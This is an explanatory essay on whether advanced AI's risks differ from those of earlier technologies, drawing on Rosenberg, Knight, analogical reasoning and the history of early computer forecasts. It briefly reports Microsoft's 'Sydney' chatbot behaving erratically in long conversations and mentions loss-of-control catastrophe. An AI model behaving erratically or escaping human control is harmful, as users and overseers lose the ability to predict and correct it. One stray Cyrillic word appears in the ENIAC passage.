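# Are the risks of advanced AI different from those of earlier technologies? The computer analogy and the unpredictability of technological impact

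## What does the comparison between AI and earlier technologies claim?

The computer analogy is an argument from history about how well anyone can predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to society. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg reports that the prevailing view before 1950 was that a few computers, doing rapid calculations for scientists and data processors, would probably meet the whole world's demand. He tells similar stories about the telephone and the laser. AI is a product of computing, so it is natural to suppose that it will surprise people too.

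Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers train the AI systems now in dispute, such as the one behind ChatGPT. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the patterns in a vast number of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules or can easily work out what they are. Companies increasingly run these systems as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system works towards it using other software, for instance to run code or send messages.

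In its plainest form the argument has three lines:

1. Nobody foresaw what computers would do.
2. AI is like the computer in this respect.
3. So nobody can foresee what AI will do.

The word "nobody" overstates the history. An early paper, *Some Thoughts About the Social Implications of Accessible Computing*, described ordinary people paying bills and balancing their bank accounts by computer, though it predicted that its guesses would look like a horseless carriage beside the modern automobile. But the argument still holds if we read it as a claim about most people and most uses.

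People draw three different practical conclusions from line 3. Each needs a further assumption, because line 3 doesn't establish whether the surprises will be good or bad, or what anyone should do about them.

Some people who make this comparison expect AI to turn out well. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) cites the unforeseen effects of printing in arguing for going ahead with AI, and Bill Gates, quoted in GeekWire's *We've done it before*, points to how people adapted to cars and personal computers. Being unable to predict AI's effects is grounds for optimism only if past surprises were good on balance and AI's will resemble them. Gates's argument also depends on the harms appearing early enough for people to respond.

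Others conclude that developers should be careful. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2023 that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them (quoted in the introduction to Cowen's essay). This conclusion also assumes that some possible outcomes are bad or permanent enough to justify sacrifices to avoid them, and that holding back would avoid them. Being unable to predict a technology's effects is not, by itself, a reason to delay it. For example, the builders of the first lasers presumably didn't foresee the compact disc, but that was no reason to delay the laser.

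One can also reject both inferences and hold that nothing follows from ignorance. Ignorance certainly does not justify confidence that powerful AI is remote. In Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018), David Friedman responded to a writer named Calo, who had placed AI that approximates all of human cognition "somewhere between a century and infinity away". Friedman pointed out that shortly before the program AlphaGo became the strongest player of the board game go, the consensus in the field was that a victory over a human champion was at least five to ten years off. But concluding that nothing follows from ignorance is reasonable only if nothing else known about AI helps to tell the outcomes apart, which is a substantial claim about the evidence. It also leaves a practical problem, since developers go on building AI while the question stays open.

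### Two questions in one analogy

People who compare AI to earlier technologies tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether AI's effects are as unpredictable as those of earlier technologies, and the second is whether the worst of those effects are of the same kind. The answer to the first can be yes and the second no, because two technologies may be equally unpredictable even if one could do far more harm.

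A person can accept the historical record of failed predictions about technology and still think AI is more dangerous than the computer was, or less. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor introduced the phrase "normal technology" for the view that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that its effects will unfold over decades. They do not claim to see very far ahead, and compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They are confident about what kind of thing AI is, and opponents such as the AI Futures Project dispute this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

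It also helps to split up the word "unforeseen", because it covers three different things.

An *unforeseen use* of a technology is one its makers did not expect. Rosenberg notes, for example, that people had taken aspirin for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks.

An *unforeseen harm* is damage that nobody expected when people adopted a technology. It can occur even when people use the technology as intended. For example, parents gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness of the liver and brain.

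An *unforeseen behaviour* is something a machine does that neither its makers nor its users intended or expected. For example, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor think its developers had not anticipated that anyone would talk to it for more than a handful of turns.

Rosenberg's list consists almost entirely of unforeseen uses and markets. He says he confined himself to technologies with significant economic consequences, and these are mostly the successes. The sample is good evidence that people fail to see what a technology will be good for, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the surprises are bad. It also has very little bearing on machines that do things nobody asked them to do.

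The Sydney case shows another gap in the argument, between lines 1 and 3. People can fail to foresee something that was foreseeable, and longer test conversations would probably have exposed the problem in this case. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that the parties who could help to foresee it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. If she is right, some AI behaviour seems unpredictable only because people haven't tried hard enough to predict it.

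### Risk, ignorance and the choice of past cases

The economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction between risk and uncertainty. In Knight (1921), *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, "risk" means that one knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. In fire insurance, for example, if one house in a thousand burns down each year and a house costs $300,000 to replace, the expected loss is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 per house per year. An insurer who covers enough houses can charge a little more than that and be confident of covering its claims without knowing which houses will burn.

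Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can calculate the probabilities, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to be grouped with similar cases. Rosenberg thinks even "uncertainty" is too weak a word for new technologies and prefers "ignorance", because decision-makers lack even a marginally informative set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and often don't know what those outcomes are. Knight also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to predict them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

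But Knight thought that unique cases still allowed some estimation. He wrote that even true uncertainties show some tendency towards regularity when grouped by nearly any similarity. A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which someone estimates the probability of a new one, and much of the disagreement about AI is about which class to use.

AI can be compared with *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or the computer, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions. Societies have adapted to these, though sometimes with serious harm. AI can also be compared with technologies capable of killing people on an enormous scale, most obviously nuclear weapons. In Canadian parliamentary proceedings carried on openparliament.ca, a speaker asked about past worries over technology agreed that many of the people who gave such warnings were wrong.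 But the speaker added that some were right, and that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and are treated very differently from the internet.

Critics often object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). That is a fair objection to copying nuclear policy wholesale. It is a weaker reason to compare AI only with electricity, since a technology can have uses everywhere and also be capable of mass harm.

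The choice of comparison affects policy even before anyone estimates the probability of harm. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers fit AI into an existing category. If they treat AI as a tool, they apply product liability; if they treat it as infrastructure, they apply safety regulation; and if they treat it as an intermediary, they apply the rules for online platforms.

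Reference classes help least with *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as an irreversible loss of control over its own future. There are no past cases to consult, and the risk can't be pooled with others as an insurer would pool it. Knight observed that a sensible person hardly ever treats a decision as completely isolated, because gains and losses even out over a lifetime of decisions. He allowed one exception, a decision that stakes one's whole fortune or one's life. Humanity facing extinction is in that position, because there would be no other outcomes to offset the loss.

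Researchers disagree about whether anyone can say something useful about such a possibility. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the papers made bold claims with little support and often gave probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. The wide range of conclusions in their sample supports this criticism. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others speculate that a certain style of AI system could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Readers can learn very little about the true probability from estimates that far apart. This is equally a reason to doubt the alarming figure and the reassuring one, and a risk isn't necessarily unlikely because nobody can calculate it.

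### When an argument by analogy is strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Thomas Reid used this form in 1785 to argue for life on other planets, which nobody has yet confirmed. He reasoned that the planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons, so it is "not unreasonable" to think that they too have inhabitants.

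Counting resemblances is evidently not enough to judge an analogy. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

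The philosopher of science Mary Hesse turned this into conditions, two of which matter most here. In the source case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to carry over. The target must also not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning from a long list of properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, before he knew the causal explanation. But he could then propose a test that was easy to carry out, writing "Let the experiment be made".

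The test gives different results for different conclusions when applied to the computer and AI. The first conclusion is that AI will have unforeseen uses, and the comparison supports it well. Rosenberg argues that people fail to foresee the uses of new technologies largely because these technologies arrive in a primitive state, and their eventual uses depend on a long run of improvements that nobody can see in advance. AI shares that feature as long as developers keep improving it.

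It is harder to infer from the computer's history that AI will turn out well, because we would have to know which features of the computer kept its surprises tolerable. Perhaps it was that a programmed machine carries out instructions somebody wrote, or that people had decades to adjust. AI already differs from the computer of 1950 in that it is trained, but we can't tell from the history of the computer whether that difference is essential. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades to adjust to AI too, but their critics don't.

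It is also possible that no feature of the computer was responsible for its benefits. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) complain that people who call AI the new printing press or the new electricity rarely specify which property the comparison rests on. They separate structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Thousands of identical texts were a structural consequence of the printing press, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also took translators and the protection of local princes. If the computer's benefits depended as much on choices as the Reformation did, AI's resemblance to the computer doesn't assure us of getting them again. Qadri and colleagues admit that the distinction is contestable. In their own example, AI's opacity may follow from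 how it works or from decisions not to invest in understanding it.

A weak analogy can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments meant to make a conclusion probable from arguments meant only to show that it deserves investigation, and the second kind can succeed with a much weaker analogy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that much of their value didn't depend on close similarity between the two. For instance, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

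According to one of the encyclopedia's textbook guidelines, an analogy is weaker the less we know about the two things compared. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument for inhabited planets because people knew too little about the other properties that might matter. The guideline is a problem for everyone who argues from the computer to AI. According to line 3 of the computer argument, we know little about AI. Anyone who accepts that line has a reason to distrust further inferences from the computer's history, including the inference that things will turn out well because they did before.

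## What did the computer's makers fail to foresee, and what did they get right?

In the late 1940s, computers were laboratory or military equipment that only a few institutions in the world had. The best-known was ENIAC, which an American team completed in 1945. It contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes (glass valves that switched electric currents on and off) and was more than 100 feet long. The US Army paid for it to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. ENIAC didn't store programs in its memory. Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing* that somebody had to re-route cables by hand and set switches to give it a new task.

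Rosenberg points out that any device that needs 18,000 tubes to work at the same time is bound to be unreliable. Suppose each tube has one chance in 10,000 of failing on a given day. The машина would then have about a 17% chance (0.9999^18,000) of getting through the day without a failure. Understandably, few people could picture such a machine in an office, let alone a home.

The Harvard Mark I shows more clearly why a handful of computers might have seemed enough. Howard Aiken, a professor of applied mathematics, designed it, and IBM built it, mostly with money from the US Navy. In *Bessie*, a chapter of his book *Reckoners*, the historian Paul Ceruzzi says it was used mainly to prepare tables of mathematical functions, which engineers need for problems about vibrations and radio signals. The first set contained over 70,000 values of eighteen digits each and took the equivalent of 45 days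 to compute, or about one value a minute. Harvard published the tables, and libraries throughout the world hold them, so an engineer who needed one of the values could look it up instead of using a computer. If computing mostly means producing tables, one machine can supply everyone, and a second is useful only when the first has too much to do.

### Who said that a few computers would be enough?

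The most explicit estimate comes from Douglas Hartree, who had built England's first differential analysers (machines that solved equations mechanically). Bowden (later Lord Bowden) visited him after joining Ferranti in 1950, when the firm had nearly finished the first digital computer that an English company had made for sale. Hartree told him that three computers then being built, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Bowden told this story in a 1969 lecture, and Landau (2008) quoted the passage, with some cuts, in *Three digital computers*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. We have only Bowden's recollection from almost twenty years later, but he added that Hartree used to tell the story against himself, which makes it fairly credible.

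People also say Howard Aiken thought the country would need very few computers. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirms from documents that Aiken did once say one or two would suffice, but he was talking about a special kind of use, not everything the United States might want computers for.

Aiken's more famous remark comes from a lecture published in 1956. He said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to share its basic logic with a machine for making out department-store bills, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". People quote the remark to show that Aiken didn't realise one machine could do both jobs. Copeland (2004), in *Unfair to Aiken*, argues that they have misread it by ignoring the context. Cook (2021), in *Differential Equations and Department Stores*,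 quotes a passage, apparently from Copeland's article, that supplies this context. Aiken was telling his audience that a machine designed for science was far from ideal for business, because scientific work put small amounts of data through complicated processing, while business work put large amounts through simple processing.

Aiken's remark made sense for the machines of the time. IBM made the 701 for scientists and the 702 for businesses. A reader commenting on Cook's post adds that LEO, a British business computer, had already been running for years, so Aiken probably knew that computers could do office work. His mistake, if he made one, was expecting the two kinds of machine to stay separate. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a single family of computers for both science and business, which Aiken's former student Fred Brooks helped develop.

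The best-known estimate is probably not genuine. Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. A blog at UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, repeats the line as fact. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, looked for its origin, and the earliest record he had found was a book of misguided predictions from 1981, 38 years after the supposed remark (Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*). Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Watson, doubts that he ever said it, and *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reproduces part of Maney's article. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computer engineers, marks the quote "probably apocryphal".

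IBM, in an explanation Shapiro quotes, says people have misunderstood something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in April 1953. He was speaking only about the 701. He said that IBM had taken a paper plan for it to about 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and had got 18. If this is the origin of the line, a remark about selling more computers than expected has been misremembered as a prediction that hardly anyone would buy one.

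Rosenberg doesn't use the famous wording. He claims only that Watson Sr. rejected the idea of a large market for computers. Ceruzzi's account gives this some support: Watson did not see much future in making scientific computers, and he expected ordinary business data processing to remain IBM's main source of income. But under Watson, IBM brought out a multiplier for its office customers in 1946 that was among the first commercial devices to calculate with electronic circuits.

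### Why were the estimates too low?

Rosenberg, who takes the early estimates from Ceruzzi's essay *An Unforeseen Revolution*, largely defends the people who made them. He thinks a low estimate was not necessarily far wrong for computers as they were just after the Second World War. In his view, the mistake was failing to foresee how much smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable the machines would become.

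The improvement depended on components that didn't exist in 1945. The transistor, which Bell Labs invented in 1947, could do the work of a vacuum tube while using far less space and power. The *New York Times* covered it deep inside the paper, in a column called "News of Radio", and suggested only that it might lead to better hearing aids. Around the end of the 1950s, engineers learned to make whole circuits, with several transistors, on a single chip. In 1971 Intel began to sell a microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on one chip. To predict the home computer, someone in 1945 would have needed to anticipate roughly this sequence, or at least have some reason to expect the cost of computing to keep falling for decades.

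Computers spread as far as they did partly because a stored-program machine can do different tasks. Without that flexibility, cheaper hardware could have led only to cheap calculators. The machine holds its instructions in memory along with its data, so a person can give it a new job by writing a new program, without rewiring it.

The theory of the general-purpose computer was older than ENIAC. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer*, describes the imaginary machine in Alan Turing's 1936 paper. The machine could in principle do any logical operation that could be mechanised, and it worked on any kind of symbol, including numbers. But many builders of early computers made little use of Turing's paper, and Ceruzzi says that in 1944 IBM's engineers and executives did not clearly see the difference between a general-purpose computer and a fancier calculator.

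A machine that can run any program can take over the work of many other machines. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) describe the computer as "dissolving" other technologies, often by replacing their insides while keeping their outward form. A digital camera, for example, still looks like a camera. To predict this in 1950, one had to ask both who needed a computer and which existing devices a computer could replace. The second answer kept changing as people wrote programs and prices fell.

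The IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken* describes Aiken as always wary of the stored program. His 1937 proposal for the Mark I had listed four differences between scientific and accounting machines. For example, a scientific machine had to handle negative as well as positive numbers, and it had to supply functions such as sines. Perhaps knowing these differences in such detail made it harder for him to imagine that they would stop mattering.

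This can't explain Hartree's estimate, though, because the three machines he was counting were all stored-program computers. It seems more likely that he went wrong by considering only "calculations". He was estimating how much mathematics Britain needed, and three machines might well have covered what scientists were doing by hand in 1950. But computers came to be used mostly for other things, such as keeping records and, later, carrying messages and playing music. Forecasters could have seen this coming from Aiken's own contrast between science and business, since a department store needs little mathematics but has many bills.

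Rosenberg's defence is also slightly too generous, because IBM underestimated demand even for machines it was about to sell. It expected five orders for the 701 from its tour and got 18. It eventually sold 19, mainly to the government, military installations and aircraft manufacturers on the West Coast, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*. Before the launch, production costs were much higher than planned, so IBM doubled the monthly charge. The History of Computer Communications website reports that customers paid it anyway, to Watson Jr.'s "total amazement".

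The error was much larger for the 650, a cheaper machine that IBM brought out in 1954. IBM originally forecast 50 sales and produced nearly 2,000 machines, about forty times as many (Computer History Museum). It didn't know how many organisations would want the machine it had designed. A failure to foresee the transistor can't explain this mistake, because the 650 still used vacuum tubes for its logic.

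### What did people foresee?

Some of the computer's makers did expect a large market. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who built ENIAC, founded the first private computer systems company, which Flamm calls a daring bet on a commercial market that did not yet exist. Konrad Zuse, who built early computers in Germany, predicted that aircraft design would come to require digital computing. According to an editors' note on a page kept by Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, the customer list for the IBM 701 bears out Zuse's prediction. More than half of the machines went to buyers in California, and half of those buyers were aircraft companies.

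Several people also described uses that became common only much later. In the essay *As We May Think* (1945), the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed the memex, a desk in which a person would keep all their books, records and letters. The user could link any two documents and follow the trail of links later, much as people now do on the web. Bush foresaw this use, but his memex stored documents on microfilm and was not a digital computer.

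Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949) was the first book on electronic computers for a broad audience. *We Have Never Been Digital*, a history column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, lists some of the uses the book discussed, including self-steering lawnmowers, automatic translation, machines that take dictation, machines that read printed text, a cooking machine that followed program tapes, and a system that would make every page of every book available. The computers Berkeley described in detail were obsolete within a few years, but his list of uses still looks good.

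In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider also predicted that people and computers would work through problems together, with the computer responding as the person thought. He imagined a network of centres, something like libraries, connected to one another and to individual users by fast communication lines. Two years later he took charge of computing research at ARPA, the US Department of Defense research agency that went on to fund the forerunner of the internet. This makes his prediction a little less impressive as a forecast, because he was in a position to help make it come true.

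Describing a use for computers is much easier than predicting that billions of people will have access to it, and good predictions of scale came later. In 1965, the paper on accessible computing described a future in which ordinary people would pay their bills by computer. The same year, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in an article that integrated circuits would lead to home computers. Home computers didn't go on sale for about another decade, but Moore had an advantage over anyone writing in 1945 because the integrated circuit already existed and he could see how quickly it was improving.

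Some people did expect the computer to bring major changes. In 1953, before any American company had used a computer for administrative work, the business systems specialist W.B. Worthington told a meeting of his colleagues that the coming changes would go far beyond those caused by printing. When companies did start using computers for this work, the results almost always disappointed them, according to *We Have Never Been Digital*. The machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than the buyers had expected.

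Hundreds of companies bought computers anyway, before anyone had shown that the machines would pay for themselves. Worthington had warned that few businesses could risk letting a competitor get a five-year lead. If many buyers thought like this, someone could have judged the usefulness of the early machines correctly and still underestimated their sales. High sales in the 1950s are evidence that the makers misjudged their customers, but they don't show that the customers got what the enthusiasts had promised.

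### How early did people describe the harms?

People described some of the most important harms when only a few computers existed. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns, published *Cybernetics* in 1948. He argued that the Industrial Revolution had devalued human muscle by making it compete with machinery, and that the new machines would do the same to the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. A year later, Berkeley asked what he should do "when a robot machine renders worthless all the skills" he had spent years developing. He also devoted a chapter to how society might control such machines.

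Wiener foresaw that automation would put people out of work, but he overestimated how many. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted that it would cause unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s. Computers and automatic machinery did eliminate much clerical and factory work over the following decades, and many people lost the value of skills they had taken years to learn. But employment grew in other occupations, and nothing like the unemployment he predicted had occurred by the end of the century.

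The debate about privacy began in earnest in the 1960s, when advisers to the US government proposed a National Data Center to combine statistical records that federal agencies kept separately. Members of Congress held hearings on the idea in 1966, and critics warned that a government able to combine all its records on a person would have a new kind of power over that person. The government never built the centre, and in 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricts what federal agencies may do with personal records. The critics had found the basic problem about thirty years before most people used the internet, but they worried mainly about large central government computers and said much less about private companies that would collect personal data from devices people bought for themselves.

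People recognized the harms that depend on networks even later, though sometimes before they happened. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) featured a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a computer network, thirteen years before the Morris worm spread across the early internet.

Wiener and Berkeley did not sell computers, but both knew the technology well, and Berkeley had helped found the leading society for people who worked on it. The harms they foresaw were easier to predict than the sales figures, which explains their foresight better than the idea that outsiders saw what the makers missed. A machine meant to do clerical work gives clerks a reason to worry, and one can see this without knowing what the machine will cost in thirty years or who will write programs for it. Similarly, anyone who knew that computers would make it cheap to combine records could work out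 that these would include records about people.

With hindsight, we look for early warnings about jobs and privacy because we know these became real problems, and we can easily overlook warnings from the same period that came to nothing. So we can't use this history to estimate what proportion of fears about a new technology come true. But it is evidence against treating the computer as a technology whose harms nobody could have foreseen. IBM's forecast for the 650 was wrong by a factor of forty, but that error had no bearing on whether Berkeley was right to worry about his skills.

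## Why are the uses of a new technology hard to foresee?

IBM already knew how to build the 650 when it underestimated demand for it. Rosenberg is mainly interested in mistakes of this kind. He thinks that once a successful launch has shown that an invention works, people still have to find out what it is for, who will pay for it and what else it needs. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had encouraged the view that the first successful launch settles the big uncertainties and leaves rivals only to copy the invention. Rosenberg gives five reasons why the remaining questions are hard, and illustrates them with historical cases, some of which fit less well than he thinks.

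### Rosenberg's five causes

One reason is that new technologies start out very primitive, as the computer did. Rosenberg's other main example is the jet engine, a kind of gas turbine. Gas turbines compress air, burn fuel in it and use the hot gas to spin a turbine. According to Rosenberg, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered gas turbines for aircraft in 1940 and judged them impractical because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. A 1,000-horsepower piston engine weighed little more than 1 pound per horsepower. Within a year the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

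This story is probably wrong, because the committee seems to have been thinking about ships. Rosenberg took the story from a 1977 book on telecommunications, which cited a US Navy bulletin. A library catalogue lists the committee's report as the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940). Two US Navy officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), report in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* that the committee recommended building and testing a gas turbine. They also put the steam machinery of a recent destroyer at about 16 pounds per horsepower. An engine of 15 pounds per horsepower would be far too heavy for an aircraft but ordinary in a ship. If this was the committee Rosenberg had in mind, it was right to take the idea seriously. The British navy had a gas turbine in a gunboat by 1947, and such engines were coming into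 wide use by the late 1950s, mostly in European navies, according to *Marine Gas Turbines*.

An earlier report is better evidence for Rosenberg's point. Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards assessed jet propulsion for the US Air Service in 1923, as NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023) recounts. He concluded that at the highest speeds of the day, about 250 miles per hour, a jet engine would burn five times as much fuel as a propeller engine, and he advised against further research. The British engineer and test pilot Frank Whittle took up the idea about five years later. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, Whittle (1945) complained of a "curious tendency" to assume that turbines and compressors had to be as inefficient as the existing ones. He expected large improvements, and he also saw that a jet engine would work better in the cold air at high altitude and that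 the aircraft's speed would help to compress the incoming air. Buckingham may well have been right about any jet engine anyone could have built in 1923.

By 1940, people who doubted the jet engine lacked information. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a German jet engine first ran in March 1937 and Whittle's a month later. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939. But NASA reports that as late as 1943, only eight people at the US government's aircraft-engine laboratory in Cleveland knew that anyone had flown one. Secrecy causes some failures of foresight, and people could have avoided these by sharing what they knew.

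Another cause is that an invention's usefulness may depend on other inventions that don't yet exist. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, which produces a concentrated beam of light, said that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to apply for a patent. Their reason, which was true at the time, was that light waves had never been important to communications. Most long-distance calls now travel as pulses of laser light through thin strands of glass called optical fibres. These fibres existed in the early 1960s but could not yet carry telephone traffic, and their first significant application was in medicine, for looking inside the body.

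Optical fibre also depended on the laser. In BBVA OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, a later essay, Rosenberg explains that the laser made it possible to use optical fibre for transmission and turned optics from a backwater into a busy field of research. So the lawyers would have had to predict that the laser would give people a reason to improve fibre, and that better fibre would then make the laser useful. Even in 1981, what Rosenberg calls an excellent book on the telecommunications industry didn't discuss fibre optics. Seven years later, the first transatlantic fibre cable could carry 40,000 conversations at once, about 290 times as many as the best cable of 1966.

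People also tend to think of a new technology as a supplement to the system they already have. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy", and Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down an offer to buy it for $100,000. But a patent's title is weak evidence of what the inventor expected, and by 1878 Bell was describing to investors a network in which a central office would connect homes, shops and factories by wire.

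Radio is a stronger example. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented it, expected to sell it to navies, steamship companies and newspapers, which would use it to send private messages where nobody could run a wire. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company similarly expected the wireless telephone to act mainly as an extension of the wired system. Both men looked for gaps in the existing network that the new device could fill. People in the 1830s and 1840s had thought of railways in the same way, as feeders for the canals, useful where canals were too difficult to dig. People who think this way can make sensible predictions about the first customers, but they can't foresee a use that the old system never had, such as broadcasting to a large audience.

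Rosenberg's fourth cause is that inventors often set out to solve one narrow problem, and their solution turns out to have other uses. He says people invented the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines and for a long time saw it only as a pump. Later improvements made it a source of power for textile factories and iron mills, then for railways and ships, and eventually for generating electricity.

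Early documents show that Thomas Savery foresaw several uses for the steam-powered pump he patented in 1698. The patent, which IET's *Where it all began raising water by fire* quotes, mentions "the working of all sorts of mills". Savery explained how this would work in his 1702 pamphlet, *The Miner's Friend*. His engine could only lift water, but falling water turns a mill wheel, so anyone with cheap coal could run a mill without a river. He also listed supplying water to towns and large houses, putting out fires and draining marshes. He thought the engine might be very useful to ships but left that to people who knew about them, even though he had separately designed a boat with paddle wheels that men turned by hand (Grace's Guide).

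Savery was trying to sell engines, so he had a reason to list as many uses as he could. But he did see that his engine was a general source of power as well as a pump. He missed the uses that needed a much lighter and more efficient engine, such as the locomotive. So the steam engine is a better example of a technology that started out primitive than of an inventor with a narrow view.

The last cause is that somebody has to identify a human need for the technology. Marconi understood how radio worked, but he had no idea that people would want it for entertainment. Even a future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly addressed a mass public. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little education, imagined radio bringing news and music into every household. A technology can also work well without meeting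 such a need. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew superbly, but it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

Sarnoff complicates Rosenberg's argument because he foresaw the main use of radio. He later led RCA, a large radio company, so he could help bring that use about, much as Licklider could with computer networks. Other people would still have found it hard to know whom to believe, since anyone listening to both Sarnoff and Marconi would have had good reason to trust Marconi, the inventor.

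### Is it ignorance, and what should institutions do about it?

Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" partly because the five causes interact, and nobody knows how. Suppose someone in 1960 gave the laser and optical fibre each a 50% chance of becoming good enough for telephone traffic. If the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be 25%. If success in one always brought success in the other, it would be 50%, and if they competed for the same researchers, it could be close to zero. Even with reasonable estimates for each technology, the chance of getting both would be very uncertain, and few people in 1960 could have made reasonable estimates for either one.

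A technology's prospects also depend on later technologies that might replace it. Communication satellites seemed to have an excellent future until fibre-optic cables took much of their business in the 1980s. By the mid-1990s, electronic sensors were threatening to replace optical fibre in medicine, the fibre's first important market.

Still, "ignorance" is too strong a word to apply to every new technology. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in a comment published with Rosenberg's paper, agrees that nobody can predict which inventions will appear and survive, and compares the problem to predicting the course of evolution. But he adds that biologists can rule some things out. If a mutation produced a 300-pound insect, for example, it would not survive. Luc Soete, another economist who commented on the paper, notes that some fields are more predictable than others. Drug research depends heavily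 on trial and error, while chip designers had for years followed a fairly straightforward path towards smaller components. However, Soete's example is about performance. The trend in chips helped Gordon Moore predict home computers, but it would have been much less useful for predicting what people would do with them.

Rosenberg doubts that people will get much better at prediction, and thinks it more useful to ask which institutions would resolve the uncertainty faster. He recommends that governments support a wide range of research and commit money in stages, without betting heavily on a single project. He criticizes the American government for concentrating on nuclear power after the war and neglecting the alternatives, and would presumably have done so even if nuclear power had gone better. He likes markets for a similar reason. Firms with different hunches try different things, and they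 have strong incentives to abandon the ones that fail. He told a 1994 conference that venture capitalists spread their investments partly because they can't tell which will succeed (Stanford University News Service, *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*).

This is good advice for finding uses, because a failed trial mostly costs the investors money, and if a firm overlooks a use, someone else can find it later. It is less clearly good advice about harms, because a trial can itself cause the harm it reveals. Mokyr also thinks that although a firm can diversify its research, society as a whole can't diversify away the uncertainty of technological change. A company with ten projects can survive the failure of nine, but everyone has to live with the technologies that come to dominate the economy.

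### How much does the choice of examples matter?

Rosenberg admits that his evidence, which consists mostly of successes, is "anecdotal". Soete suspects a further bias, in that historians may write about certain technologies because their effects were unexpected. This would explain why the famous examples are surprising.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 20 out of 100 important technologies ended up with a main use that nobody expected. Historians write about 18 of these, because they make good stories, but only 8 of the other 80. Readers will then think that about 69% of important technologies (18 of 26) are surprising, when the true figure is 20%. We don't know the real numbers, and we can't work out from a list like Rosenberg's whether the true share is nearer to 20% or 69%.

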